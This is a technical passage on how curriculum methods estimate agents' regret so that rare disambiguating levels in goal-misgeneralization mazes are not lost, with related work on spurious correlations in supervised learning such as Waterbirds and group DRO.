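Three other scores use the value network, a part of the agent that PPO trains to predict the return still to come. Write v(sₜ) for its prediction at step t, rₜ for the reward and T for the number of steps. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) resembles max-latest, but it subtracts these predictions instead of the measured average:

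MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − v(sₜ))

R_max is again the highest return so far. Positive value loss (PVL) leaves it out and measures how far results exceed the predictions:

δₜ = rₜ + γv(sₜ₊₁) − v(sₜ)

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ)

The error δₜ is positive when the situation one step later looks better than predicted, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later errors.

Maximised negative advantage (MNA), which Mead and colleagues proposed in January 2026, measures how far results fall short. Let Fₜ(n) be the forecast made n steps after step t, which adds the rewards collected since then to the prediction for the rest:

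Fₜ(n) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿv(sₜ₊ₙ)

Gₜ(n) = max(Fₜ(0), …, Fₜ(n)) − Fₜ(n)

MNA = S × (1/T) Σₜ (1 − λ) Σₙ λⁿGₜ(n)

In an environment without chance events, the highest predicted return can't exceed the best possible return if the predictions are accurate. Real predictions can be too high, even for unsolvable levels, so Mead and colleagues added the factor S, which is 0 if the agent has never solved the level and 1 otherwise.

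Learnability, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate of p, does not estimate regret.

### One maze through every score

In the earlier maze, the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse and the corner is 12 steps away in another direction. The table gives scores, calculated rather than measured, for mice that reach the cheese in none, 5%, half or all of their attempts. The calculations assume many attempts, successes by the shortest path, failures that end in the corner, and a λ of 0.95. They also assume that the value network correctly predicts the mouse's average return until the mouse arrives at the cheese or the corner.

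| Attempts that reach the cheese | 0% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Oracle-latest | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Max-latest | 0 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 0 | 0.97 | 0.71 | About 0 |
| PVL | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0 |
| MNA | 0 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0 |

The scales differ, but a generator that ranks levels only needs the order within a row.

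If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a disambiguating maze, its regret there is at its highest, but every score except the oracle's is 0, just as it would be if the mouse had mastered the maze. An ordinary maze where the mouse sometimes wastes a single step has a max-latest score of up to 0.001. That is enough to rank it above the disambiguating maze, which a full buffer then discards.

A single success can keep the max-latest score high, because V̂_max then stays at 0.981 however often the mouse goes back to the corner. But the success has to come before the generator drops the maze. A new maze gets one stretch of 128 steps, and a failed attempt uses all of them. If the mouse reaches the cheese 5% of the time, 19 in 20 new mazes score 0. Even a success scores 0 if it is the only completed attempt, because the highest return and the average are then the same. At an α of 0.00001, replay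 draws about 31 disambiguating mazes in a run, so on average at most one or two of them would score above 0 on the first visit.

Those will tend to be mazes where the cheese is so close to the mouse's usual route to the corner that a random step or two is enough to reach it. Learning to take that cheese may make the mouse more likely to find cheese farther away. This could explain why max-latest raised the played fraction q above α in both cheese environments.

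### Regret multiplied by the chance of success

Learnability ranks the two middle columns in the opposite order from regret. The maze the mouse solves 5% of the time gets 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and the one it solves half the time gets 0.25, although regret is nearly twice as high in the first maze.

In a solvable maze, regret is roughly 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, so learnability, p(1 − p), is roughly regret multiplied by the success rate. In rough terms, *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) justifies this formula by treating p as the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement. Positive value loss (PVL) behaves in much the same way when the value network is accurate. The agent does better than predicted in a share p of attempts, by about 1 − p each time, so the average is roughly proportional to p(1 − p).

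For a mouse with the wrong goal, the effect of learnability depends on how often the mouse solves ordinary mazes. The formula gives the same score for a 5% success rate as for 95%, so a disambiguating maze that the mouse solves 5% of the time outranks the ordinary mazes once the mouse solves those more than 95% of the time. Until then, the generator would favour ordinary mazes that the mouse has half learned.

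This argument is based on the formula, not on an experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, and no test seems to have appeared since.

Sampling for Learnability, a method Rutherford and colleagues built on this score, would have a further problem with very rare levels. By default, it samples 5,000 levels, plays each for 2,000 steps and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It trains on a mix of these and new random levels for 50 updates, then replaces the 1,000 with a fresh selection. At an α of 0.00001, only about one in 20 of the 5,000-level samples would contain a disambiguating maze, and the method would not carry that maze over to the next selection. The 2,000 steps also allow only about 15 failed attempts per level, so a maze that the agent solves in 5% of attempts would show no successes,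 and score 0, nearly half the time.

### What the common scores track

The table assumes that the value network predicts accurately. Rutherford and colleagues tested MaxMC and PVL with an actual value network, using a simulated robot that steers around obstacles with a laser range sensor. They took an agent trained with replay and MaxMC, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and scored each level. Both scores rose with the success rate, with a correlation of 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for PVL.

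In solvable levels, regret falls as success rises, but the scores tended to be higher for levels where the agent succeeded more often. Much of the agent's training went to levels it had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network was inaccurate because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

They also trained agents on solvable levels scored by 1 − p, which approximates exact regret. These agents did about as well as those trained with Sampling for Learnability, both on each method's own worst levels and on a hand-designed test set. No other method matched Sampling for Learnability on both. Regret therefore seems a good criterion when it can be calculated. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score performed poorly because impossible levels scored highest.

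A score that rises with success would be worse for the mouse than no score. A mouse with the wrong goal succeeds in ordinary mazes and fails in disambiguating ones, so the generator would push q below α. The robot's results may not carry over to the mouse, because the mouse sees the whole maze, which should make returns easier to predict, and because max-latest uses measured returns instead of the value network.

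### The failure in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used max-latest, which estimates the best possible return from measured returns. When it used the oracle instead, ACCEL was robust at every positive α tested. The two versions differed only in how they obtained the best possible return.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the failure to how few chests disambiguating levels contain. The mouse is less likely to earn a high return by chance in these levels, so its best return so far is further below the best possible return.

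This can reverse a ranking, as in the following invented example. Suppose the mouse averages a return of 1.5 in a disambiguating level where its best so far is 1.9 and the best possible is 2.9. The max-latest estimate is 0.4, while the true regret is 1.4. In an ordinary level, suppose the mouse averages 2.0 and has already achieved the best possible return of 2.9. Max-latest and true regret are then both 0.9. The generator ranks the ordinary level higher, although the mouse has more to learn in the disambiguating one.

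ACCEL then makes the error worse, because under the identity rule every edited copy of an ordinary level is also ordinary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility became a disadvantage here, since biased estimates distorted its choice of levels even more than they distorted replay's. ACCEL did equally badly under the binomial rule when it used max-latest.

A consistent mistake is even harder to detect. A mouse that collects all ten keys before opening any chest, and takes the same route every time, gets the same return every time. Its highest return equals its average, so max-latest is 0. Learnability does not apply directly, because it requires each attempt to be a success or a failure. Rutherford and colleagues suggest the variance of returns as a possible replacement in such tasks, but that would also be 0 here. A real policy varies a little, so its scores would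 be small rather than exactly 0.

### The evidence for MNA

Mead and colleagues compared the scores in three environments: the ordinary mazes and key mazes from their tests of DEGen, and a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to storage places. The table gives average success rates on hand-designed test levels over eight training runs.

| Method and score | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
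|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Sampling for Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| Replay, PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Replay, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Replay, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |

In the key mazes, replay with either of the older scores did worse than domain randomization, much as ACCEL with max-latest had in Keys and Chests. Replacing MaxMC with MNA raised replay's success rate from 29% to 84%. Mead and colleagues argue that the older scores reward high returns, which an agent rarely gets in the hardest levels. PAIRED, which estimates regret from a second agent's return, also did extremely poorly in these mazes, probably because that agent had not learned to use the key either.

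Sokoban is a counterexample, so no single score was best in every environment. ACCEL reached 21% there with MNA and 51% with MaxMC. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the rest are probably difficult. Mead and colleagues suspect that MaxMC works better when hard levels already make up a large share of the levels that score above 0.

We can only infer how MNA would treat a mouse with the wrong goal. If the value network's predictions are accurate, MNA scores the maze that the mouse solves 5% of the time lower than the one it solves half the time, as learnability does. But the value network may have learned the same proxy as the policy, and so predict a reward of 1 in the corner. When the mouse arrives there and gets nothing, the prediction drops sharply, which MNA is designed to detect. The maze solved 5% of the time would then score about 0.06 and the other about 0.03,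 the same order as their true regret.

The factor S would still set the score to 0 in any maze that the mouse had never solved. In the cheese maze, a program could instead check whether a path to the cheese exists, but many tasks have no such test.

### Errors that hide a level

Many errors in estimating regret only slow learning. An error that shifts all scores by about the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Chance variation in the latest return evens out as the mouse replays a maze and the program rescores it. If the generator overrates mazes that the mouse has mastered, it wastes training on them, but the disambiguating mazes can stay in the buffer. Learnability's bias towards half-learned ordinary mazes should fade as the mouse masters them.

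A false score of 0 does not correct itself in this way. The score would rise if the mouse reached the cheese, but the mouse gets no more attempts at a maze that the generator has dropped. Suppose the mouse has a 1% chance of reaching the cheese in each attempt. Its chance of at least one success is 95% if the oracle keeps the maze in the buffer for 300 attempts, but only 1% if the generator drops the maze after one. Max-latest, learnability and MNA can all produce this error. *Dreaming in Code* adds another barrier. It builds new levels only from ones that the agent solves at least half the time, so it could not build on a maze that the mouse usually fails.

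When the buffer is full, ordinary levels with overestimated regret can also displace disambiguating ones. The size of an estimation error therefore matters less than whether it pushes a disambiguating level out of the buffer.

Giving the mouse more attempts at each new maze before scoring it would reduce the number of false zeros. If the mouse has a 1% chance of reaching the cheese on each attempt, 100 attempts would produce at least one success in 63% of these mazes, but scoring would take about a hundred times as much computation. If the mouse has practically no chance of reaching the cheese, even exact regret helps little, because the generator would keep replaying a maze that almost never gives the mouse a reward to learn from.

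## Whether the supply lasts as training goes on

Once a generator has found disambiguating mazes and scored them correctly, the mouse practises in them and its regret there falls. A method that picks levels by regret therefore stops supplying these mazes when the training succeeds.

### The feedback loop

When a mouse trains with replay and an exact regret score, its regret is at first high in nearly every solvable maze, so little pushes the played fraction q above α. As the mouse masters the ordinary mazes, its regret there drops towards 0 but stays near 0.98 in the disambiguating ones, so q climbs. Once the mouse learns to go to the cheese, its regret falls in the disambiguating mazes too, and q should drop again. After that, the ranking depends on small remaining errors, such as an occasional wasted step, which have little to do with the cheese's position.

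If the mouse later starts going to the corner again, regret rises and the disambiguating mazes should return. How fast they return depends on whether any are still in the buffer. The staleness term makes the mouse replay old mazes occasionally, and one failure on a disambiguating maze is enough to restore its high score. Even max-latest gives these mazes a high score, because the program has recorded the mouse's earlier success on them, whereas a newly drawn maze may score 0.

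If the buffer has dropped all its disambiguating mazes, the generator must draw a new one. With replay and an α of 0.00001, that takes another 6 million training steps on average, and nothing corrects the mouse during that time.

The minimax regret guarantee does not ensure that disambiguating levels keep appearing. When the mouse has zero regret on every level, all distributions of levels are equally good for the adversary, including one with no disambiguating levels. An ideal policy would stay the same from then on, but a real network keeps changing with every update.

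No published measurement shows q going through these phases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report q as an average over training. An average of 20% could mean that disambiguating levels made up 20% of training throughout, or that they made up all of the first fifth and none of the rest. A low average isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a mouse that learns the right goal early would lower it.

There is some indirect evidence that the right goal lasts. Cheese on a Dish extended the regret-based runs from 200 million to 500 million steps and tested the policies every 100 million. Longer training slightly reduced misgeneralization. The paper describes no relapse, though tests so far apart could miss a short one.

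### Regret that practice cannot remove

The loop depends on practice lowering regret. This can fail when the agent sees only part of the level. Suppose the mouse sees only the cells around it, and some mazes consist of a corridor that ends in a junction. The cheese lies out of sight down one arm, and entering the other arm ends the episode, but the mouse cannot tell which arm holds the cheese.

Without discounting, a mouse that turns left with probability p has a regret of 1 − p if the cheese is on the left and p if it is on the right. The larger of the two is never below 0.5, so the mouse does best against an adversary by turning left half the time, which gives a regret of 0.5 in both versions. Training cannot reduce this regret, called irreducible regret, because it comes from missing information.

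Suppose we also add disambiguating mazes in which the cheese is in plain view, and the mouse still runs to the corner in 30% of attempts.

| Maze | Regret now | Regret after ideal practice | Learnability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, cheese out of sight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cheese in view, away from the corner | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Cheese in view, in the corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An exact regret maximiser chooses only the junction mazes, where the mouse has nothing left to learn. It returns to the disambiguating mazes only if the mouse starts missing the cheese there more than half the time. Ranking mazes by learnability gives the same order, because the mouse succeeds half the time in the junction mazes and that success rate gets the highest possible score.

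The junction mazes can cause this even if they are rare. Over a full run, replay draws so many mazes that a type making up only 0.13% of the source could fill the whole buffer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapt their guarantee to this situation in a third theorem. Let Φ be the set of policies available to an agent with a limited view, which must behave the same way whenever they have seen the same things. The lowest achievable worst-case regret, R, is now a minimum over Φ and may be above 0. For a deployment distribution Λ_D, the irreducible regret gap is

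g(Λ_D) = R − min over π in Φ of G(π; Λ_D)

and every policy within ε of the minimax regret objective satisfies

V(π; Λ_D) ≥ max over π′ in Φ of V(π′; Λ_D) − ε − g(Λ_D)

The proof resembles the one for fully visible levels. The policy's regret in deployment is at most R + ε. Some of that regret is unavoidable for any policy in Φ, and subtracting this part leaves a shortfall of at most ε + g(Λ_D).

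In the example, R is 0.5. If every deployment maze has the cheese in view, some policy has no regret there, so g is 0.5 and the guarantee allows the mouse to miss the cheese half the time. If deployment consists of the two junction mazes in equal numbers, g is 0 and the guarantee is as strict as when the agent sees everything. The mice in the researchers' experiments saw the whole maze, so the results don't show how often a gap like this arises.

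### Setting the stuck levels aside

Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation. Their remedy is a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which replaces the single game between agent and adversary with a series of games:

1. The agent and the adversary play the usual game until neither can gain by changing strategy.
2. The designer sets aside the levels that the adversary is playing, and fixes the agent's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in them.
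3. The two play again over the remaining levels, with the agent free to change only what it does in other sequences.
4. The process repeats until no levels remain.

They prove that each new game leaves regret in the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the highest regret among the remaining levels, so the final policy is still a minimax regret policy. In the example, after the first game uses up the junction mazes, the disambiguating mazes have the highest regret, and the mouse trains in them until it stops running to the corner.

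This works only if the mouse can tell the two kinds of maze apart. If a disambiguating maze starts with a corridor just like the one before the junction, the mouse's behaviour in that corridor is already fixed, and the later games can't correct a mistake it makes there.

Beukman and colleagues approximate the series with an algorithm called ReMiDi, which fills one replay buffer after another and trains on each for a fixed time. They compared it with robust replay, using exact regret for both. In one test the agent had to pull the right lever out of 64. Some levels showed the answer, while others hid it and multiplied the reward or penalty by ten. When the answer was hidden, both methods' agents were right about once in 64 tries. When it was visible, the ReMiDi agent was always right, but the robust replay agent failed because it had hardly ever trained on such levels.

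The pattern was similar for four simulated robots, which had to either walk forward or guess an arbitrary action, depending on the level. ReMiDi's average walking scores ranged from 193 to 344, and replay's from −50 to 126. The results were less one-sided in a maze experiment where the adversary could blindfold the agent. Replay trained its agent almost entirely on blindfolded levels, but the agent still solved many ordinary test mazes.

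The researchers deliberately built irreducible regret into all these environments, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One explanation they offer is that current methods estimate regret badly. An estimator good enough to stop overlooking disambiguating levels might therefore also make a generator more likely to get stuck. A practical limitation of ReMiDi is that it needs to know which sequences of observations the earlier levels can produce. None of the tests involved a proxy goal.

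### Disambiguating episodes that arrive late

When α is small, the mouse may train for a long time before it sees its first disambiguating maze, and by then it may have a settled habit of running to the corner. Brown and Young offer some evidence on whether early goals survive later training. Of the 108 maze agents in this part of their study, 12 learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 went on to a second stage with a new goal object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

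After the second stage, agents still favoured a colour or shape that only the first object had, much more than agents whose first object lacked it. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and limited the preference for the new one. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

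For the mouse, persistence would mean that late practice teaches it to value cheese without removing its preference for the corner. Inhibition would mean that the preference for cheese forms slowly. But the comparison is loose, because the first object was absent from the second-stage mazes. Agents lost nothing by continuing to value it, and an agent that had learned to go to red things could still reach the red cross. In a disambiguating maze the corner is still there, and a mouse that stays in it gets no reward.

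The order of the stages also mattered less overall than these cases suggest. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history and fitted it to a larger set of 298 agents. Ignoring the order of the stages raised the prediction error only from 0.151 to 0.153, while using only the last stage raised it to 0.204. Each agent came from a single training run, and the tasks followed a fixed schedule, whereas an adaptive curriculum might bring the old conflict back whenever the agent relapsed.

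The cheese experiments suggest that an agent can still learn the right goal when disambiguating episodes start late. With ACCEL at an α of 0.00001, the first disambiguating maze arrives after about 13 million training steps on average, more than twice the combined length of Brown and Young's two stages. The mouse still learned the right goal when the program scored regret exactly. In Cheese on a Dish, the longer runs of domain randomization at an α of 0.1% also corrected the mouse late in training. Neither group ran a direct test, which would keep the number of disambiguating episodes the same and vary only when they arrive.

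### A learner that stops improving

Disambiguating levels also help little if the network has become worse at learning. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, looked for this decline in Kinetix, a large family of generated physics tasks. Their standard runs lasted 2 billion steps, ten times as long as the mouse's.

Agents trained with replay earned more reward than agents trained with domain randomization, but their value networks became worse at predicting which situations would turn out better than others, and the networks' representations of different situations became more alike. In the most complex tasks, replay kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved and that had low learnability.

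This looks like regret stagnation but may have a different cause. Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not show that the regret in those levels was irreducible, and they suggest that the agent may have lost some of its ability to learn from them. If so, setting the levels aside would be a mistake, because a method like ReMiDi could make permanent the mouse's habit of running to the corner in the mazes that should correct it.

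The researchers then changed the learner but kept the same rule for choosing levels. They limited the size of the network's weights and trained the value network to predict probabilities for different ranges of return instead of a single number. Together, these changes improved results with replay, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability. They also helped with domain randomization, so adaptive curricula are probably not the only cause of the problem.

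Two of the experiments bear on whether a goal would last. In one, the researchers extended replay on the simplest tasks from 2 billion steps to 5 billion. The ordinary agent's return declined, while the stabilised agent's kept rising. In the other, they trained agents on simple tasks, then harder ones, then simple ones again. The ordinary agent lost much of what it had gained on the harder tasks, and the stabilised agent kept more of it. A mouse that has learned to find cheese anywhere and then goes back to mostly ordinary mazes is in a similar position, although these agents were losing skill and had no proxy goal to revert to.

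The study covers one family of tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO, and does not establish which of the internal changes caused the decline. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that the feedback loop will always correct a relapse. The loop can bring the right mazes back, but the network must still be able to learn from them, and many regret scores depend on the same value network that was deteriorating.

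### When the agent cannot see the rare condition

Making rare levels common can teach an agent the wrong behavior when the best action depends on how common those levels really are. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that occasionally have invisible black ice. If a generator constantly produces icy roads, the car may learn to drive very slowly even in fine weather.

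They tested the idea in a game where the agent makes its way through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one of the two is correct in each level, and the agent can't see which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and pays 3, while the banana pays 10 when it is correct. The average payoffs are

apple: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1

banana: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0

so the agent should always eat the banana. The apple becomes the better choice only if it is correct in more than 10/13 of levels, or about 77%.

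An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 in apple levels and 0 in banana levels, so a regret-maximising generator produces apple levels. The agent then switches to apples, which raises its regret in banana levels to 10, so the generator switches to banana levels, and the cycle never settles. Even if the two reached an equilibrium, the agent would eat the banana only 77% of the time and earn about 2.79 on average instead of 3.0.

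In the experiment, replay did switch rapidly between the two kinds of level, and its agents did worse than those trained with domain randomization. The researchers fixed this by always drawing the correct fruit at its true rate and letting replay control only the rooms. This version did best, and its agents learned to choose the banana.

That remedy, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, gives up control of the hidden condition. A car would then seldom practise on ice. Their method SAMPLR keeps the practice and corrects what the agent learns from it. At each step of a replayed level:

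1. The agent chooses an action from what it has observed in the level, which may have far more ice than usual.
2. The program calculates how likely ice is, given the true base rate and everything the agent has observed so far.
3. A second simulator copies the car's current position and motion, and redraws the ice according to those probabilities.
4. The agent learns from the reward and the next state that its action produces in this second simulator.

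The generator therefore selects the situations the agent practises in, but does not change how much ice the agent learns to expect there. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the resulting policy is close to the best possible in every level, including rare ones, as judged by the true base rates.

The agents trained on tracks where about 6% of the surface was icy on average, and were then tested on copies of Formula One circuits. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

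| Ice on the test track | Domain randomization | Replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as in training | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR helped most on very icy tracks and reduced performance very little at the usual rates of ice. Ordinary replay did worst in every row because it gave the agent less ice than random sampling did, not because it made the agent too cautious. Selection by regret does not always favour the rare condition, and here it favoured clear tracks, probably because an agent can earn more reward on them and so can have higher regret.

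None of this affects a mouse that sees the whole maze. Jiang and colleagues show that changing the mix of levels doesn't change the best policy if the agent's observations reveal which level it is in and the new mix includes every level. Beukman and colleagues object to the second condition, since an adversary may choose only levels with irreducible regret.

If the mouse sees only its surroundings, and the cheese is in the corner in 99.9% of mazes, trying the corner first is sensible. A generator that nearly always moves the cheese would train the mouse out of this habit. SAMPLR could prevent this, but the designer has to supply the base rate. If the designer used the rate from the training distribution, the mouse would learn to expect cheese in the corner, which would be a mistake if the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment. Using the deployment rate would avoid this mistake, but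 the designer would already have to know that the cheese was going to move.

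## How large a minority supervised learning needs

Domain randomization worked in the cheese mazes once disambiguating levels made up about 1% of the mix in one environment and about 10% in the other. A similar problem arises in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. Supervised learning researchers have varied for years how many training examples contradict a misleading pattern, so their results are an obvious place to look for a general threshold.

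### Birds and backgrounds

The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. A model has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the background is a misleading feature that usually agrees with the label but does not determine it.

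Bird and background together define four groups. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are the majority groups, and the other two are the minority groups. The minority fraction, m, is theminority groups' combined share of the training examples. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and its m is about 5%. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images.

A model that looked only at the background would label 95% of the training images correctly. Its average error would be low even though it got the other 5% wrong, so researchers also report worst-group error, the highest error rate in any one group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image network until it labelled every training image correctly. On new images, its average error was 2.7% and its worst-group error was 40%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the label is hair colour and the misleading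 feature is gender, the figures were 5.2% and 58.9%. CelebA's smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

The minority needed in this literature varies widely by task. A minority of 0.1% was enough in one task described below, while 10% was too small in another. Part of the reason is how a large network handles the few examples that contradict the misleading feature.

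### Memorising the exceptions

A larger model can make more errors on the minority, even though it usually makes fewer on average. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained networks of different widths on CelebA and gave the smaller groups extra weight so that all four groups counted equally. The narrowest network did not fit all its training images, and its worst-group error on new images was 25.6%. Wider networks fitted every training image, but their worst-group error on new images rose above 60%.

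They then built artificial data to find out why. Each of the 3,000 training examples has a label of 1 or −1 and a list of 200 numbers. The first hundred are core features, which scatter around the label with a variance of 100. The other hundred are misleading features, which scatter with a variance of only 1 around a second value. That value equals the label in 90% of the examples and is its opposite in the rest, so m is 10%.

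The results resembled those on CelebA. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data, and the error of the largest models levelled off at about 55%. The effect depended on the majority fraction, 1 − m, and on how informative the misleading features were compared with the core ones, measured as the ratio of the two variances (100 in the main experiment). With equal groups, larger models did better on the worst group too. Larger models did worse only when the variance ratio was at least 1.

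Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that large models tend to fit the training data with as little memorisation as possible. Memorising an example means fitting it through incidental details that don't help with any other example.

A rough count, which simplifies their argument, shows how this could produce a threshold. The average of a hundred core features has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1 around the label, so its sign is wrong about 16% of the time. A model that relies on the core features would have to memorise about 480 of the 3,000 examples. The average of the misleading features has the wrong sign almost only in the minority, so a model that relies on them has to memorise just those 300 examples. If m were 20%, the minority would be 600 examples, and relying on the core features would require less memorisation.

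The break-even point is thus about 16%, but only for this amount of noise. If the variance of the core features were 25 instead of 100, their average would have the wrong sign about 2.3% of the time, and a minority of 2.3% would be enough to reach break-even. (A real model can mix the two kinds of feature, so these figures are only indicative.)

The paper proves a version of this for a simpler linear model with many pure noise features that it can use to memorise examples. The sum of a model's squared weights measures how much it memorises. This sum grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the misleading feature, and with the number of all examples if it uses the core feature. If the minority is at most one example in 2,001, the misleading feature is precise enough and there are enough noise features, worst-group error is at least two thirds with high probability. In a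 comparable case, a model without noise features, which can't memorise, has a worst-group error below one quarter. The 1 in 2,001 limit is an assumption of the proof, and the experiments show the same harm with a minority of 10%.

### Discarding the majority

Giving the minority examples more weight did not help the large models. Once a linear classifier of this kind can fit every example, training without a penalty on large parameters leads to the same solution however the examples are weighted. That solution keeps the training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the two labels.

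Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had more success when they threw away majority examples at random until all four groups were the same size. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training images. A large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the images. The two networks had similar average errors, at 11.1% and 11.3% respectively.

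The number of blond men in training stayed at 1,387 while their share rose from under 1% to 25%. For a network that can memorise, the number of minority examples may therefore matter less than the number of majority examples it can classify correctly using the misleading feature.

Later papers checked directly whether models memorise minority examples. *FairDropout* (2025) found a large gap between training and test accuracy for minority groups in CelebA. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that its models often labelled all the minority training examples correctly but did poorly on new ones, especially when the misleading feature was as simple as background brightness.

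In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues tried to locate memorization inside a network trained on Waterbirds. They switched off the one to three units with the largest weights or the largest effect on a group's loss. This changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups, but by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. Accuracy on new minority images stayed fairly stable, as expected if the units stored particular training images.

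The evidence is suggestive, but a change of 11.96 points is only about 22 photographs. This network had also labelled just 48% of its training images of landbirds on water correctly, so it had not memorised most of them.

### Shifting weight to the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues had earlier tried to reduce worst-group error directly, with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

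minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example from one of the groups.
2. Multiply that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the model's loss on the example, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

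Groups with high loss therefore gain influence, as high-regret levels do under a regret-maximising adversary. But a network that has memorised its training data has almost no loss in any group, which leaves little basis for weighting one group above another. The method became reliable only when the researchers stopped the network from fitting all its training data, either by strongly penalising large parameters or by ending training early.

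| Worst-group error on new images | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 78.7% | 15.4% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.3% | 14.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 62.2% | 13.3% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 75.0% | 11.7% |

The same restrictions made ordinary training worse. A network that can't fit all the data fails to fit the minority first, because that adds least to the average loss. So with the 5% minority in Waterbirds, worst-group error was 93% or 14%, depending on the training objective.

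The number of examples still matters under the strong penalty. In Waterbirds, the smallest group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. The researchers compensated by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant they tuned. For the same C, this term is about five times as large for 56 waterbirds on land as for 1,387 blond men. Adding it lowered worst-group error on Waterbirds from 15.4% to 9.5% but raised average error from 3.4% to 6.3%.

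Giving small groups a fixed extra weight also worked on Waterbirds once the researchers had tuned the penalty and the stopping time. Worst-group error was 12.0%, close to group DRO's 8.6%. The method failed on MultiNLI, a language task in which words such as "never" are a misleading sign that two sentences contradict each other. Its worst-group error there was 35.2%, compared with 33.6% for ordinary training and 22.3% for group DRO. Fixed weights don't adjust for how hard a group is to learn, and here they seem to have overemphasised the rare group.

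### Finding the minority by its errors

Group DRO needs to know which group each training example belongs to, so someone has to have noticed the misleading feature and labelled it. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoided most of this work by using a first model's mistakes to find the minority:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
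3. Train a second model with each of these examples repeated a fixed number of times.

Across Waterbirds, CelebA and two language tasks, this lowered worst-group error by an average of 16.2 points compared with ordinary training. It closed 75% of the gap to group DRO, but average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The method also outperformed one that recalculates at every step which examples have the highest loss.

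The first model must have learned the misleading feature but not yet memorised the exceptions. If it trains for too long, the list may be empty. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and the number of repeats using a small validation set with group labels, and found these labels essential. The method therefore reduces but does not remove the need to know the misleading feature in advance.

The list need not be very accurate. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses a different signal to detect the minority in Waterbirds, and flags about twice as many examples as the minority contains. Rebalancing on these examples still lowered worst-group error from 42.7% to 19.2% in a single training run. Mistakenly giving extra weight to a majority example does little harm, but a minority example that the method misses gets no extra weight.

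### When nothing can be memorised
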